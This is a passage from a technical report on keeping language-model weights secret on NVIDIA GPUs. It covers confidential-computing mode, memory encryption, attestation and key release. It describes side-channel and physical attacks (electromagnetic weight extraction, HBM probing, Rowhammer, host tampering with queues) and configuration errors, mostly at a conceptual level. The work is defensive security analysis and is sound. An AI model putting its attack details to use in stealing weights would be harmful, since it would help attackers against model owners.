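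None of these timing attacks has recovered weights, mainly because multiplying by a large table takes about the same time whatever numbers are in it, so timing reveals little beyond the table's size. Electromagnetic emissions, which the next section covers, do vary with the numbers. Zhu and colleagues compared Hermes with eight earlier attacks and credited only two with recovering any of a model's weights. One watched memory accesses on a specialised accelerator, and the other fed noise into a network whose architecture the attacker already knew. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, reports that researchers have not yet systematically studied side channels specific to language models inside TEEs. The lack of a successful theft is therefore only moderately reassuring.

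Timing channels are more dangerous if a program inside the protected area is working for the thief, because it can deliberately create delays to send data out. Nazaraliyev and colleagues sent about 8,100 bits per second this way, and Song and colleagues sent 20. Sending 70 GB of weights would take about two years at the faster rate and almost 900 years at the slower one. But a thief who had already copied the encrypted file would need only the decryption key, and a 256-bit key would take 13 seconds even at the slower rate.

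## Judging whether the GPU package protects its own memory

The H100 leaves weights unencrypted in HBM even in confidential mode, because NVIDIA's engineers consider this memory secure against common physical attack tools such as interposers. The memory chips sit inside the same sealed package as the GPU die, so an attacker can't plug a device in between them. That reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who has a chip laboratory or who can learn the weights without touching the memory.

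### How HBM connects to the GPU die

An HBM stack consists of memory chips piled on a base chip, with metal connections running vertically through the silicon. Several stacks sit next to the GPU die on a thin slice of silicon, a permanent part of the package that holds the wires between them. Engineers call this slice an interposer, but "carrier" is less confusing because "interposer" can also mean a device that an attacker inserts into a bus.

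The wires that carry the weights stay inside the package. They run a few millimetres through the carrier, underneath the chips, and the solder joints at their ends are roughly a twentieth of a millimetre apart. Each memory stack has 1,024 data wires and the H100 uses five stacks, for a total of 5,120 wires. Together they carry 3.35 TB/s, or a little over 5 billion bits per second each. A tap on one wire would collect about 14 MB of a 70 GB model, mostly as single bits of numbers from every layer. Because the traffic repeats, a thief could in principle tap the wires one after another, but each new contact risks breaking the chip.

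Modern GPU packages have many layers, dense wiring and protective coatings, and Gu and colleagues judge that opening one has a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon. A thief would also have to keep the GPU running, and an H100 can draw 700 watts and has a cooler covering the surface the thief needs to open. Cutting the power erases the weights, so the thief cannot take a loaded GPU to a laboratory and extract them there. The thief would have to alter the package first, put the GPU back into service and wait for the owner to load a model. Attestation might not reveal the change, because it checks the GPU's identity, firmware and settings, and a passive tap affects none of them. An owner worried about this attack therefore needs to know where each GPU was before it was installed.

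An attack through the chip's own test port would be less invasive. Nertney states that the H100 disables the usual test port, JTAG, in confidential mode.

No published attack appears to have read HBM on a working GPU by opening its package. Gu and colleagues' review of attacks on GPU hardware covers electromagnetic leaks, shared caches, faulty partitioning and injected code, but no probing of HBM. This absence is some evidence that the attack is difficult, but weaker evidence about what a state can do, because an intelligence agency that succeeded would have no reason to publish, and few university teams can afford to ruin a series of data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA's assumption looks sound against a technician or a cloud operator without a laboratory, but nobody has publicly tested it against a state.

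### Memory chips on the circuit board

Many GPUs use GDDR memory instead of HBM. GDDR chips are soldered to the circuit board around the GPU, and their wires run across the board, where an attacker can reach them without opening any package. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell PCB with double-sided 96GB GDDR7 detailed* shows the workstation version of one card that uses GDDR, with memory chips on both sides of the board.

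The server version of the same card supports confidential mode. NVIDIA's *Where AI and Graphics Converge* calls it the first "universal" GPU (one for both graphics and AI) to do so. According to NVIDIA's 2025 datasheet, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition*, the card's memory moves 1,597 GB/s over 512 data wires. It has a tenth as many wires as an H100, but each carries about 25 billion bits per second, almost five times as much. A thief reading these wires would need fewer contacts but faster recording equipment.

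NVIDIA (2025) states in the release notes for its confidential-computing software that "transactions between the GPU and external video memory DRAM are encrypted". The entries for Hopper GPUs and the Blackwell B200, which use HBM, have no such statement. NVIDIA seems to treat the edge of the package as its security boundary and to encrypt whatever crosses it.

The table compares four GPUs. The second-to-last column gives the number of 16-byte AES blocks a cipher would have to process each second to match the memory's bandwidth.

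| GPU | Memory and its place | Bandwidth | AES blocks per second | Does NVIDIA say that it encrypts the memory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM3, in the package | 3.35 TB/s | 210 billion | No, it says the memory is unencrypted |
| B200 | HBM3E, in the package | about 8 TB/s | 500 billion | Not in the release notes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR7, on the board | 1.6 TB/s | 100 billion | Yes |
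| Rubin | HBM4, in the package | about 22 TB/s | 1,375 billion | Not on its product page |

The bandwidths for Blackwell and Rubin come from VentureBeat. For Rubin, NVIDIA promises a system that "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". That description fits memory encryption and a firewall that keeps the host out of GPU memory equally well. Unless NVIDIA states otherwise, an owner should assume that HBM4 holds the weights in plaintext.

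Jain and colleagues attribute HBM's lack of encryption to prohibitive overhead, yet NVIDIA sells a GDDR7 card whose encrypted memory runs at nearly half the speed of the H100's. It is unclear from the datasheet whether the card reaches 1,597 GB/s in confidential mode, so the overhead could be higher than that figure suggests. Encrypting Rubin's memory would be harder, since it is about fourteen times as fast as the card's. But encryption at the card's speeds is evidently possible, and the H100 may lack it as much because NVIDIA trusts the package as because of performance.

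The release notes for the GDDR7 card don't specify which cipher it uses, whether it detects altered data, or whether it hides memory addresses, so a buyer would still need to ask. Visible addresses would matter because DeepSniffer, the attack that infers a model's layers from memory traffic, needs only the addresses.

### Adding encryption to HBM

A cipher for HBM would sit in the memory controller, the part of the GPU die that reads and writes memory. It would encrypt each block, typically 64 bytes, before writing it and decrypt it after reading it back.

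The usual method is counter mode. The controller uses a secret key to encrypt the block's address and a counter, producing a random-looking string called a pad. It then XORs the data with the pad, which flips each data bit where the pad has a 1. Applying the same pad again restores the data. The controller can compute the pad while the block is still on its way from memory, so decryption adds little delay.

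The controller must never encrypt two different values with the same pad. If it did, an attacker could XOR the two ciphertexts, which cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the two plaintexts. The counter prevents this reuse by increasing with every write.

Weights are an easy case for this method because the serving program writes them once, when it loads the model, and then only reads them. The controller could therefore keep a single counter on the die for all 70 GB of them. Each block would still get its own pad because its address is different. This would be enough to defeat a thief who can only eavesdrop. The stored context of users' conversations changes constantly and would need its own counters.

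Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker who alters memory. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, and the GPU can't detect the change. Attackers can sometimes flip bits using only software. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in the rows next to them. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that two teams did this in April 2026 on NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 memory. One attack, GeForge, flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060. Both teams used the flips to corrupt the tables that map GPU memory, then took control of the host's memory. Their attacks work only when the host's IOMMU, which limits the memory that devices can reach, is off, as it is by default. A third attack works even with the IOMMU on. All three are attacks on integrity, and the attacker carries them out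 by running a program on the GPU, without attaching anything to it.

To detect changes, the controller stores an authentication tag with each block. It uses a secret key to compute the tag from the data, the address and the counter. At each read, it recomputes the tag and stops if the result differs from the stored one. With an 8-byte tag, a forged block has about one chance in 18 billion billion of passing.

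The tags add 8 bytes for every 64 bytes of data, or 12.5%, so 80 GB of data needs 10 GB of tags. If the tags have to share the H100's 80 GB with the data, about 71 GB is left for data. The 70 GB model would still fit, but the space for users' conversations would shrink from 10 GB to about 1 GB, so the server could handle far fewer users at once.

Tags don't stop replay, in which an attacker records a block with its tag and later puts both back in place of newer data. The controller can catch this if it knows the block's current counter, but 80 GB contains 1.25 billion blocks, and a die has no space for that many counters. They have to be stored in memory, where full 8-byte counters would take up another 10 GB, so designers pack many short ones together. An attacker can also replay the counters stored there.

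An integrity tree solves this problem. The controller puts the counters into groups of, say, eight and protects each group with another counter one level up. It repeats this until a single value remains, which it keeps on the die. An attacker who restores an old counter would also have to restore everything above it, and can't reach the value on the die. With groups of eight, a tree over 1.25 billion blocks has eleven levels. A read could require a check at every level, but the controller can skip most of them if it keeps recently used parts of the tree on the die.

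The extra traffic slows the model down even if the cipher keeps up. When the GPU reads weights in order, one 64-byte fetch brings the tags for eight blocks, so traffic rises by 12.5%. For a single user, the time per token would rise from 21 to 23.5 milliseconds, and output would fall from 48 to about 42 tokens per second. Scattered reads would add proportionally more traffic, because each might fetch a whole block of tags to use only one. Reading separate counters and tree levels adds further traffic.

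These are estimates based on the amount of data moved, not measurements. Outside researchers can't put a new memory controller into an H100 to check them. Graviton, an academic design for a confidential GPU, had the same problem. Gu and colleagues note that its designers could evaluate it only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is closed.

An owner who mainly wants to keep weights secret doesn't need all of this. Encryption with one shared counter would defeat a passive tap, with no tags or tree and almost no extra memory traffic. The tags and tree add traffic to protect against an attacker who can also write to memory.

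### Data that remains after power loss

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge that gradually leaks away without power. Ordinary memory can stay readable for seconds after the power is cut, or for minutes if chilled. In a cold boot attack, a thief cuts the power and copies whatever data is left, either by restarting the machine with their own software or by moving the memory modules to another machine.

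Because HBM stacks can't be unplugged, the thief would normally have to restart the GPU and read the memory through it. The H100 guards against this at reset. According to Nertney, switching confidential mode on or off requires a reset, during which the GPU locks its memory until its firmware has scrubbed it. The firmware also clears the registers and the smaller memories on the die before a new user gets the GPU. This protection depends on the firmware being genuine, and the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

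A thief could avoid the lock by prying a stack off the carrier before the charge fades, but the package is difficult to open and the thief would have only seconds or minutes. GDDR chips are easier to remove, but on the RTX PRO 6000 they should contain only ciphertext, which is useless to a thief as long as the key stays in the GPU and is lost when the power goes off. An owner who retires a GPU can reset it and leave it unpowered for a few hours, after which neither type of memory should hold any weights.

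### Recovering weights from electromagnetic emissions

Encrypting HBM would not stop an attacker who measures electromagnetic radiation from the GPU's cores, because the cores work on plaintext. When a register changes value, each bit that flips draws a little current, and changing currents radiate, so flipping more bits produces a slightly stronger signal.

Suppose a register starts at 0 and the GPU multiplies an input of 5 by an unknown weight. If the weight is 3, the register changes to 15 (1111 in binary) and four bits flip, but if it is 2, the register changes to 10 (1010) and two bits flip. The attacker can learn almost nothing from one recording, called a trace, because thousands of other circuits are switching at the same time. The attacker therefore collects traces for many known inputs and calculates how many bits each possible weight would have flipped each time. Only the right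 weight gives predictions that rise and fall with the measured signal.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to extract a network's weights from a GPU in this way. They attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as drones and cameras, and assumed that the thief already knew the network's architecture. They removed the heatsinks and measured right next to the chip. For the older board, they spent ten days collecting up to 20 million traces, and then needed about six minutes of computing for each 16-bit weight. They recovered weights from the first layers of an image classifier that has millions of weights. They lacked the computing resources to recover the rest, but believed a well-funded company or state could.

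*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, extended the attack to tensor cores, the units that do most of the multiplication in language models. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and the team predicted the signal of a whole group instead of a single thread. They also combined several moments in each trace at which the GPU used the same weight. Recovering one weight then took about 10,000 traces, compared with an average of 300,000 for each 8-bit weight in *BarraCUDA*.

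| Target | Distance | Traces | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, image classifier (*BarraCUDA*) | Next to the chip | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters of 16 bits, from two layers |
| Jetson Orin Nano, image classifier (*BarraCUDA*) | Next to the chip | Up to 3 million | 316 weights of 8 bits, from one layer |
| Jetson Orin Nano with tensor cores, two-layer network (*Kraken*) | Next to the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer |
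| RTX 4090, Llama 3.2 1B (*Kraken*) | 100 cm, through glass | 2 million | One weight, with two others narrowed down |

The attack from a metre away comes closer than any other to the case of a large GPU running a language model, but its result is very limited. The team watched a register that depends on eight weights at once and assumed that they knew seven of them, which left 5,106 possible values for the eighth. They tried this on one weight in each of three tables in the model's first layer. The correct value ranked first in one table, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The team describes the attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

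An attacker also has less control over the inputs to a language model. On the Jetson, the team set three of every four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result. A language model's user chooses tokens, which the model converts each into a fixed list of numbers that the user can't set freely. *Kraken* concludes that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the tensor cores, which nobody has done.

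Coarser facts are easier to pick up from a distance. *Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that many NVIDIA and AMD GPUs leak information about their work through signals that travel over the air. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes another 2022 attack that inferred the number of layers in a network from such signals. Neither attack obtained weights. *Energon* (2025) used a GPU's power consumption and heat to learn about transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

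Emissions can also reveal what a model writes. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) measured emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, while its CPU ran Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a classifier on traces of 50 sensitive words, such as names of illnesses, and it was 97.2% accurate at identifying which one the model was producing. For words outside the training set, the correct token ranked in the top 100 of about 128,000 67% of the time. They could also reconstruct the rough meaning of prompts. Their method relies on public weights, so it threatens users of an open model more than the owner of a secret one.

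### From a Jetson to a data-centre GPU

An H100 has 132 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain the cores, compared with eight on the Jetson Orin Nano. *BarraCUDA* suggests that an attacker could cover a large GPU with several probes recording in parallel, at a higher cost. Cooling is another obstacle, and *Kraken* warns that even a desktop RTX 4090 may overheat and shut down once its heatsink is off. On a busy server, the GPU also processes many users' requests together, and an attacker knows only the inputs they sent.

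Computing time is an even bigger obstacle for the thief. *BarraCUDA* reports about five minutes for each 8-bit weight once the traces are ready. At that rate, 70 billion weights would take one machine about 665,000 years, or 100,000 machines almost seven years. This estimate is optimistic for the thief because it assumes that every weight leaks as clearly as those in the first layer of a small network.

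But a thief may not need all the weights. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. *Kraken* points out that only the additional weights are secret. At the same five minutes per weight, extracting 10 million of them would take 95 years on one machine, or about five weeks on 1,000. The thief would still have to deal with cooling, probes and unknown inputs, but a lightly adapted open model is a much more realistic target than a large proprietary one.

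For now, the memory bus of the host's CPU is a greater risk to the owner of a 70-billion-parameter model than electromagnetic radiation from the GPU. But attacks that use this radiation need fewer traces than they used to, so owners whose weights must stay secret for many years have reason to plan ahead. According to *Kraken*, metal shielding should stop leaks at a distance. It would not stop someone who can place a probe on the chip, inside the shield, and the known defences, such as shuffling the order of multiplications, slow the model down. NVIDIA acknowledged the *BarraCUDA* findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

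## Moving weights into the GPU under encryption

Because the H100 keeps weights in plaintext in its HBM, its confidential mode has to bring them in without exposing them on PCIe and then stop the host from reading them back out. Encrypting the link alone would achieve little, since a host with a modified driver can read an ordinary GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA introduced the mode with the H100 in 2023, and Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver release 590 still moves data the same way on both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

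### Pairing the GPU with a confidential virtual machine

The H100's confidential computing mode requires a confidential virtual machine, which holds the weights, the serving program and NVIDIA's driver. The CPU encrypts this virtual machine's memory with a key that no other virtual machine uses, and blocks the hypervisor and all devices from accessing the virtual machine's private pages.

GPUs normally fetch data from main memory themselves through direct memory access (DMA), but the H100, like the host, cannot read the virtual machine's private pages. The virtual machine can mark other pages as shared, which lets both the host and the GPU read them. NVIDIA's driver puts its staging buffers in these shared pages, so the virtual machine has to encrypt everything before placing it there.

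In the August 2025 release, NVIDIA allows one GPU per confidential virtual machine in this mode, though a server can run several such pairs. The setting applies to each GPU separately. NVIDIA and Microsoft engineers Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) point out in their talk *Hopper Confidential Computing* that a server can run protected and unprotected GPUs side by side. So even if a provider says a server "supports" confidential computing, a tenant can't assume that their own GPU is using it.

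### Starting the GPU from known firmware

Only the host can switch the mode on, even though the mode is meant to keep the host out. This is acceptable because the tenant can check the result afterwards. The host writes the setting into a small permanent memory on the card and resets the GPU. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the GPU's firmware then scrubs the memory, sets up the firewall and only after that enables PCIe. The host therefore can't reach the GPU over PCIe before the firewall is up.

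This protection depends on genuine firmware, which the H100 loads in stages. A small processor called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first, from code permanently built into the chip. Some boards have a separate security chip that checks the FSP's firmware, according to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. The driver then gives the FSP the location, hash and signature of the next piece of firmware. The FSP runs that piece only if the signature is valid, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. That piece then checks and loads the main firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU. According to the forum answer, the last processor in the chain is SEC2, which checks and decrypts commands in confidential mode.

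The driver places these firmware images in unprotected memory, where a hostile host can alter them. An altered image no longer matches its signature, so the GPU fails to start and the attacker's code never runs. But a valid signature doesn't prove that the firmware is recent or free of flaws, so attestation also has to check the version.

Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA said in its 2023 talk that the FSP sets up the mode and attests the GPU, but said in its patents that SEC2 does. They think the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

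### Agreeing on keys through an untrusted host

The driver and the GPU now need a shared secret, but every message between them passes through the host. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and opening encrypted sessions. Its key exchange is a version of Diffie-Hellman, which lets two parties create a shared secret even if someone else can read their messages.

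A toy version of the key exchange uses the public numbers 5 and 23. The driver secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The GPU secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends the remainder, 19. The driver then raises 19 to the power of 6, the GPU raises 8 to the power of 15, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 2. The host has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19, but neither secret power. With numbers this small, it could find the secret powers by trial and error, but real exchanges use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to find them.

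A host that can alter messages could also run one key exchange with the driver and a separate one with the GPU, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. To rule this out, the GPU proves its identity with a key that NVIDIA burned into the chip, and the tenant checks that proof during attestation.

From the shared secret, the driver and the GPU derive 44 separate keys, which Gu and colleagues identified in the driver.

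| Part of the GPU | What its keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | The driver's management commands and the replies, small memory transfers, fault reports | 6 |
| SEC2 | Commands that set up secure channels or erase memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for applications and the driver | 32 |

The weights are encrypted in transit with the application keys of the copy engines, the units that move data in and out of GPU memory. Each direction has its own key, so the driver and the GPU can count their messages separately without encrypting two messages with the same combination of key and count. Someone who stole one application key would still lack the keys for the driver's traffic.

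The GPU allows only one such session between resets. If the driver unloads, the keys are lost and the GPU needs a reset, which also wipes its memory. Operators prevent this by running the driver in persistence mode, which keeps it loaded when no program is using the GPU.

### Closing memory and registers to the host

The firewall splits GPU memory into a large protected region and a small unprotected one. The host can't read or write the protected region over PCIe, and the compute engines, which do the model's arithmetic, can't reach anything outside it. Copy engines can move data across the boundary, but only with encryption on. A faulty program on the GPU therefore can't write plaintext weights to memory that the host can read. It can still send them back to the virtual machine, where a malicious serving program could send them out over the network.

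The host also loses access to most of the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that software uses to configure and monitor the chip. NVIDIA doesn't publish a full list of these registers, so Gu and colleagues measured the effect with a program that acted as a hostile host. In each mode, the program tried to read the H100's entire 16 MB register space 4 bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads.

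| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the card, for example to reset it. But nobody outside the company can say what all 1,042 fields contain, and the researchers ask NVIDIA to explain them. Their scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones a host could write to. A zero is also ambiguous, because it may come from a hidden register or from an address with no register.

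### Following one block of weights

Suppose the serving program has decrypted a 70 GB model inside the confidential virtual machine and sends the GPU a command to load it. NVIDIA's documents describe the following route for each block.

1. The block starts as plaintext in the virtual machine's private memory, where the CPU's own encryption protects it from the host.
2. NVIDIA's CUDA library, through which programs use the GPU, encrypts the block and computes an authentication tag for it. *PipeLLM* (2024), a paper on speeding up this step, explains that the library detects confidential mode by itself, so the serving program needs no changes.
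3. The library writes the ciphertext and the tag into a staging buffer. The host can read and alter this buffer.
4. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, so a device on the link also records only ciphertext.
5. The copy engine checks the tag. If it is correct, the engine decrypts the block and writes the plaintext into the protected region.

The model's answers take the same route in reverse. The copy engine encrypts them and writes them into a staging buffer, then the software in the virtual machine checks and decrypts them.

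*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) provides some outside evidence for this account. It reports a test that moved 8.25 GiB from a Blackwell GPU to the virtual machine and counted calls to the decryption function of OpenSSL, the open-source library that does the cryptography on the CPU. The function ran 17,505 times and processed 8.44 GiB, or about 517 KB per call. That total is slightly more than the data sent, so the bulk data evidently did not bypass decryption. The test covered only data leaving the GPU, while weights mostly travel the other way. If loading uses buffers of the same size, a 70 GB model crosses the link in about 135,000 blocks.

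### Detecting altered and replayed blocks

The cipher on the link is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It encrypts in counter mode, the method described earlier for HBM, in which AES produces a random-looking pad and the sender XORs the data with it. The pads here depend on an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that changes with every message, and on the position within the message:

ciphertext block i = plaintext block i XOR AES(key, IV, i + 1)

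A 517 KB message contains about 32,000 blocks of 16 bytes, each with its own pad. The next message has a new IV and so new pads, which means the same weights produce different ciphertext each time they cross the link. With a fixed IV, the host could tell when the same data was sent again.

The IV doesn't stop the host from flipping bits in the staging buffer, which would flip the same bits of the weights. The tag reveals such changes. The sender encrypts a block of zeros to get a secret value H, then combines it with all n blocks of ciphertext, C₁ to Cₙ:

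tag = C₁·Hⁿ⁺¹ ⊕ C₂·Hⁿ ⊕ … ⊕ Cₙ·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ AES(key, IV, 1)

Here ⊕ is XOR, L encodes the length of the message, and the multiplication is a special kind that combines two 16-byte blocks into a third. Changing any part of the ciphertext changes the sum. An attacker who doesn't know H can't compute the matching tag and has almost no chance of guessing it.

A replayed block is harder to catch because its ciphertext and tag are genuine. For example, AES-GCM alone would accept a block from an old version of the model if the GPU used the IV that came with it. But as Nertney explains, the receiver ignores any IV in the message and uses its own counter, which it increments after each successful decryption. Suppose the GPU has just accepted message 41, so its counter is now 42. The host can then try several things.

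| Message in the staging buffer | IV used to encrypt it | IV the GPU uses to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine next message | 42 | 42 | Tag matches, and the GPU decrypts the message |
| Message 41 again | 41 | 42 | Tag does not match |
| Message 42 with one bit changed | 42 | 42 | Tag does not match |
| Message 43, with 42 left out | 43 | 42 | Tag does not match |

When message 41 arrives again, its tag includes AES(key, 41, 1), but the GPU computes its tag using AES(key, 42, 1). The tags differ, so the transfer fails with an error. The host can interrupt the service this way, but it can also do so by cutting the power, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes denial of service.

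These protections fail if the sender ever uses an IV twice with the same key. The two messages then share their pads, which exposes the XOR of their plaintexts, as it would in encrypted HBM. XORing the tags also removes the AES term and leaves an equation whose only unknown is H. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a single reuse could let attackers infer "the secret key". They could find H and use it to forge tags, but they could not recover the AES key. Gu and colleagues found that several channels on one copy engine share the same keys and count their IVs separately. NVIDIA therefore has to keep the channels' IVs from overlapping, but the researchers don't describe how.

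The sender also has to stop when it runs out of IVs, and NVIDIA warns that transfers then fail. A full 96-bit counter has about 8 × 10^28 values and would never run out in practice, so the warning suggests that only part of the IV is free to count messages. NVIDIA's remedy is to replace the keys regularly, but the August 2025 release didn't support this on Blackwell GPUs or in Protected PCIe, the mode for several Hopper GPUs. Protected PCIe users had to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

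Keeping one key for a long time also gives an eavesdropper more ciphertext to analyse. Loading 70 GB uses about 4.4 billion AES blocks. By the standard bound for counter mode, this gives an attacker roughly a one in 37 billion billion chance of telling the ciphertext from random data, and doing that is still far from reading it. The chance grows with the square of the traffic, so changing keys matters more for a server that streams weights from CPU memory all day.

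### Checking the mode from outside

Most of this account comes from NVIDIA, which keeps the GPU's firmware and much of its software closed. Gu and colleagues, a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, published the most detailed outside examination at MLSys 2026. They connected one of the eight H100s in an AMD server to a confidential virtual machine. They recorded every exchange with the GPU by adding code to two NVIDIA drivers whose source is public. They also replaced OpenSSL with a version that logged each encryption, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. Finally, they read the staging buffers from the hypervisor, as a hostile administrator would.

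The team found six paths by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Path | What a hostile host can see or change | What it does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | When commands pass, and the type of some of them; it can also move the queue's pointers | The contents of commands and replies |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | Whether a transfer is large or small, from its timing | The data |
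| Reports of memory faults | That a fault has occurred | The details of the fault |
| Unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU memory | The queue and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others | The pages, or the commands that move them |
| Erasing freed memory | The erase commands; it can also fake the signal that erasing has finished | The ability to alter a command unnoticed |
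| CUDA, which carries the weights, prompts and programs | Unknown | Unknown |

On the management path, the driver encrypts each command but leaves the queue around it in plaintext. The host can see how many slots a command fills, which reveals the type of longer commands with high accuracy. This could tell an attacker when a tenant starts a program or allocates memory, but not what the model contains. More worryingly, the host can also change the queue's pointers. The researchers conclude that the host could use this to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, but they don't report carrying out such an attack. If this path uses changing IVs as Nertney describes, a repeated command should fail its tag check and cause an error.

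The timing leak on the second path is minor. The team recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of a virtual machine, each no larger than 4,096 bytes, totaling at most 18 MB. The host could tell the 4,096-byte transfers from those of 8 to 256 bytes because the larger ones took noticeably longer. The leak on the fault path is even smaller because faults are rare.

The weaknesses in unified memory and in erasing both involve SEC2. SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but can't encrypt it, and none of the 44 listed keys is for messages from SEC2 to the driver. Its completion signals are therefore unprotected in shared memory. The driver also leaves SEC2's queue unprotected and signs the commands without encrypting them. For unified memory, these commands contain no secrets and only set up 16 pairs of other channels, whose queues are in the protected region. A host could point SEC2 to a different list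 of commands, but SEC2 should reject any with an invalid signature.

A host might get the driver to reuse memory that still contains old data by faking the signal that erasing has finished. The data would stay in the protected region, where the host can't read it, so the likely danger is that it reaches another program in the same virtual machine. The GPU also wipes all its memory at every reset, without relying on such signals.

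None of these leaks exposes weights. But the weights use the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues could not fully examine because NVIDIA's CUDA runtime and user-mode driver are closed-source. They saw the driver fetch the copy engines' keys and call OpenSSL to encrypt data, which fits NVIDIA's description. For the rest, they offer what they call "reasoned speculation" about what NVIDIA would have to protect. Their conference slides conclude that the mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". That claim is slightly stronger than those in their paper, which lists both secrecy and integrity on the CUDA path as unknown.

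The later count of OpenSSL calls on Blackwell fills part of this gap because it accounts for all the bulk data in the test, but it doesn't cover the smaller messages that launch programs on the GPU. If NVIDIA left the memory addresses in those messages in plaintext, a host could probably work out the model's architecture, much as the Hermes attack did, but it wouldn't have the weights. An owner who needs more certainty would have to get NVIDIA to open the code to an independent reviewer.

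### Configuration errors that defeat the mode

For most tenants, a wrong setting is more likely to cause problems than a flaw in the protocol. NVIDIA offers three settings: off, on and devtools. Devtools lets developers find out why a program is slow by enabling performance counters that confidential mode normally disables because they could leak information about the workload.

NVIDIA's sources disagree about how much protection remains in devtools mode. Nertney writes in the white paper that the encryption and staging buffers stay on. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's table of modes lists the protections as off and says the driver only follows the same code paths. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* also contrasts devtools with "full encryption mode". An owner should assume that devtools doesn't protect the weights.

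It is easy to end up in devtools by accident. The example command for changing the mode in *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) selects devtools, which prompted the question in the forum. Later in the guide, the tenant checks for the line "CC status: ON". The guide doesn't establish that this line would read differently in devtools, so seeing it is not enough to confirm full protection.

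The GPU also gives no obvious warning when it is in devtools mode. With confidential computing fully on, the driver accepts no work until someone in the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready, which they should do only after attestation. NVIDIA acknowledges that in devtools the GPU is already marked as ready, so the model loads and runs normally. The error appears only in attestation, which fails because the GPU's measurements differ from the expected ones. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists devtools and an unsupported driver or firmware version as possible causes of this mismatch. An operator who assumes the cause is just a version problem and skips the check may be sending weights to an unprotected GPU.

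The table lists this error with others that a tenant or auditor should look for.

| Error | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mode left off | Weights cross PCIe in plaintext, and the host can read GPU memory | The status line does not read "ON" |
| Mode set to devtools | Performance counters are open, and other protections may be off | Attestation fails, but programs run normally |
| Ordinary virtual machine instead of a confidential one | The host can read the weights and session keys in main memory | The boot log doesn't list the CPU's protection, and CPU attestation fails |
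| GPU marked as ready before attestation | The GPU accepts weights before anyone has checked it | No error message; the start-up script reveals it |
| Attestation policy with too few checks | A GPU with the wrong firmware or settings can pass | No error message; the policy file reveals it |
| Persistence mode off | No leak, but the GPU loses its keys when the driver unloads | The GPU stops working until its next reset |

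A boot log is weak evidence because a host that controls an unprotected virtual machine can fake the log. CPU attestation is much harder to fake.

Google Cloud instructs tenants to set the ready mark again after every reboot, and an operator may well automate this with a start-up script. If the script doesn't wait for attestation to succeed, the mark provides no protection.

A careless policy can make attestation almost meaningless. The sample code in Nertney's deployment guide requires only that the virtual machine has an NVIDIA GPU and that the GPU returned a report. The guide also gives a full policy with 28 checks, including whether the signature is valid and whether the measurements match. Both policies return "True" when they pass, so an auditor has to read the policy to find out what the tenant checked.

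## Checking the hardware before releasing the key

The host can copy the encrypted weights freely, so the owner can protect them only by limiting which machines receive the key. Once a hostile machine has the key, the owner cannot take it back. The owner keeps the key on a separate server, called a key broker, which controls its release.

### From the challenge to the key

A release takes six steps.

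1. The virtual machine asks for the key. The broker answers with a fresh random challenge, for which NVIDIA's procedure requires at least 128 bits.
2. The virtual machine creates a key pair and keeps the private half in its protected memory. It hashes the public half together with the challenge and passes the hash to the CPU.
3. The CPU signs a report that contains this hash and a measurement of the software in the virtual machine.
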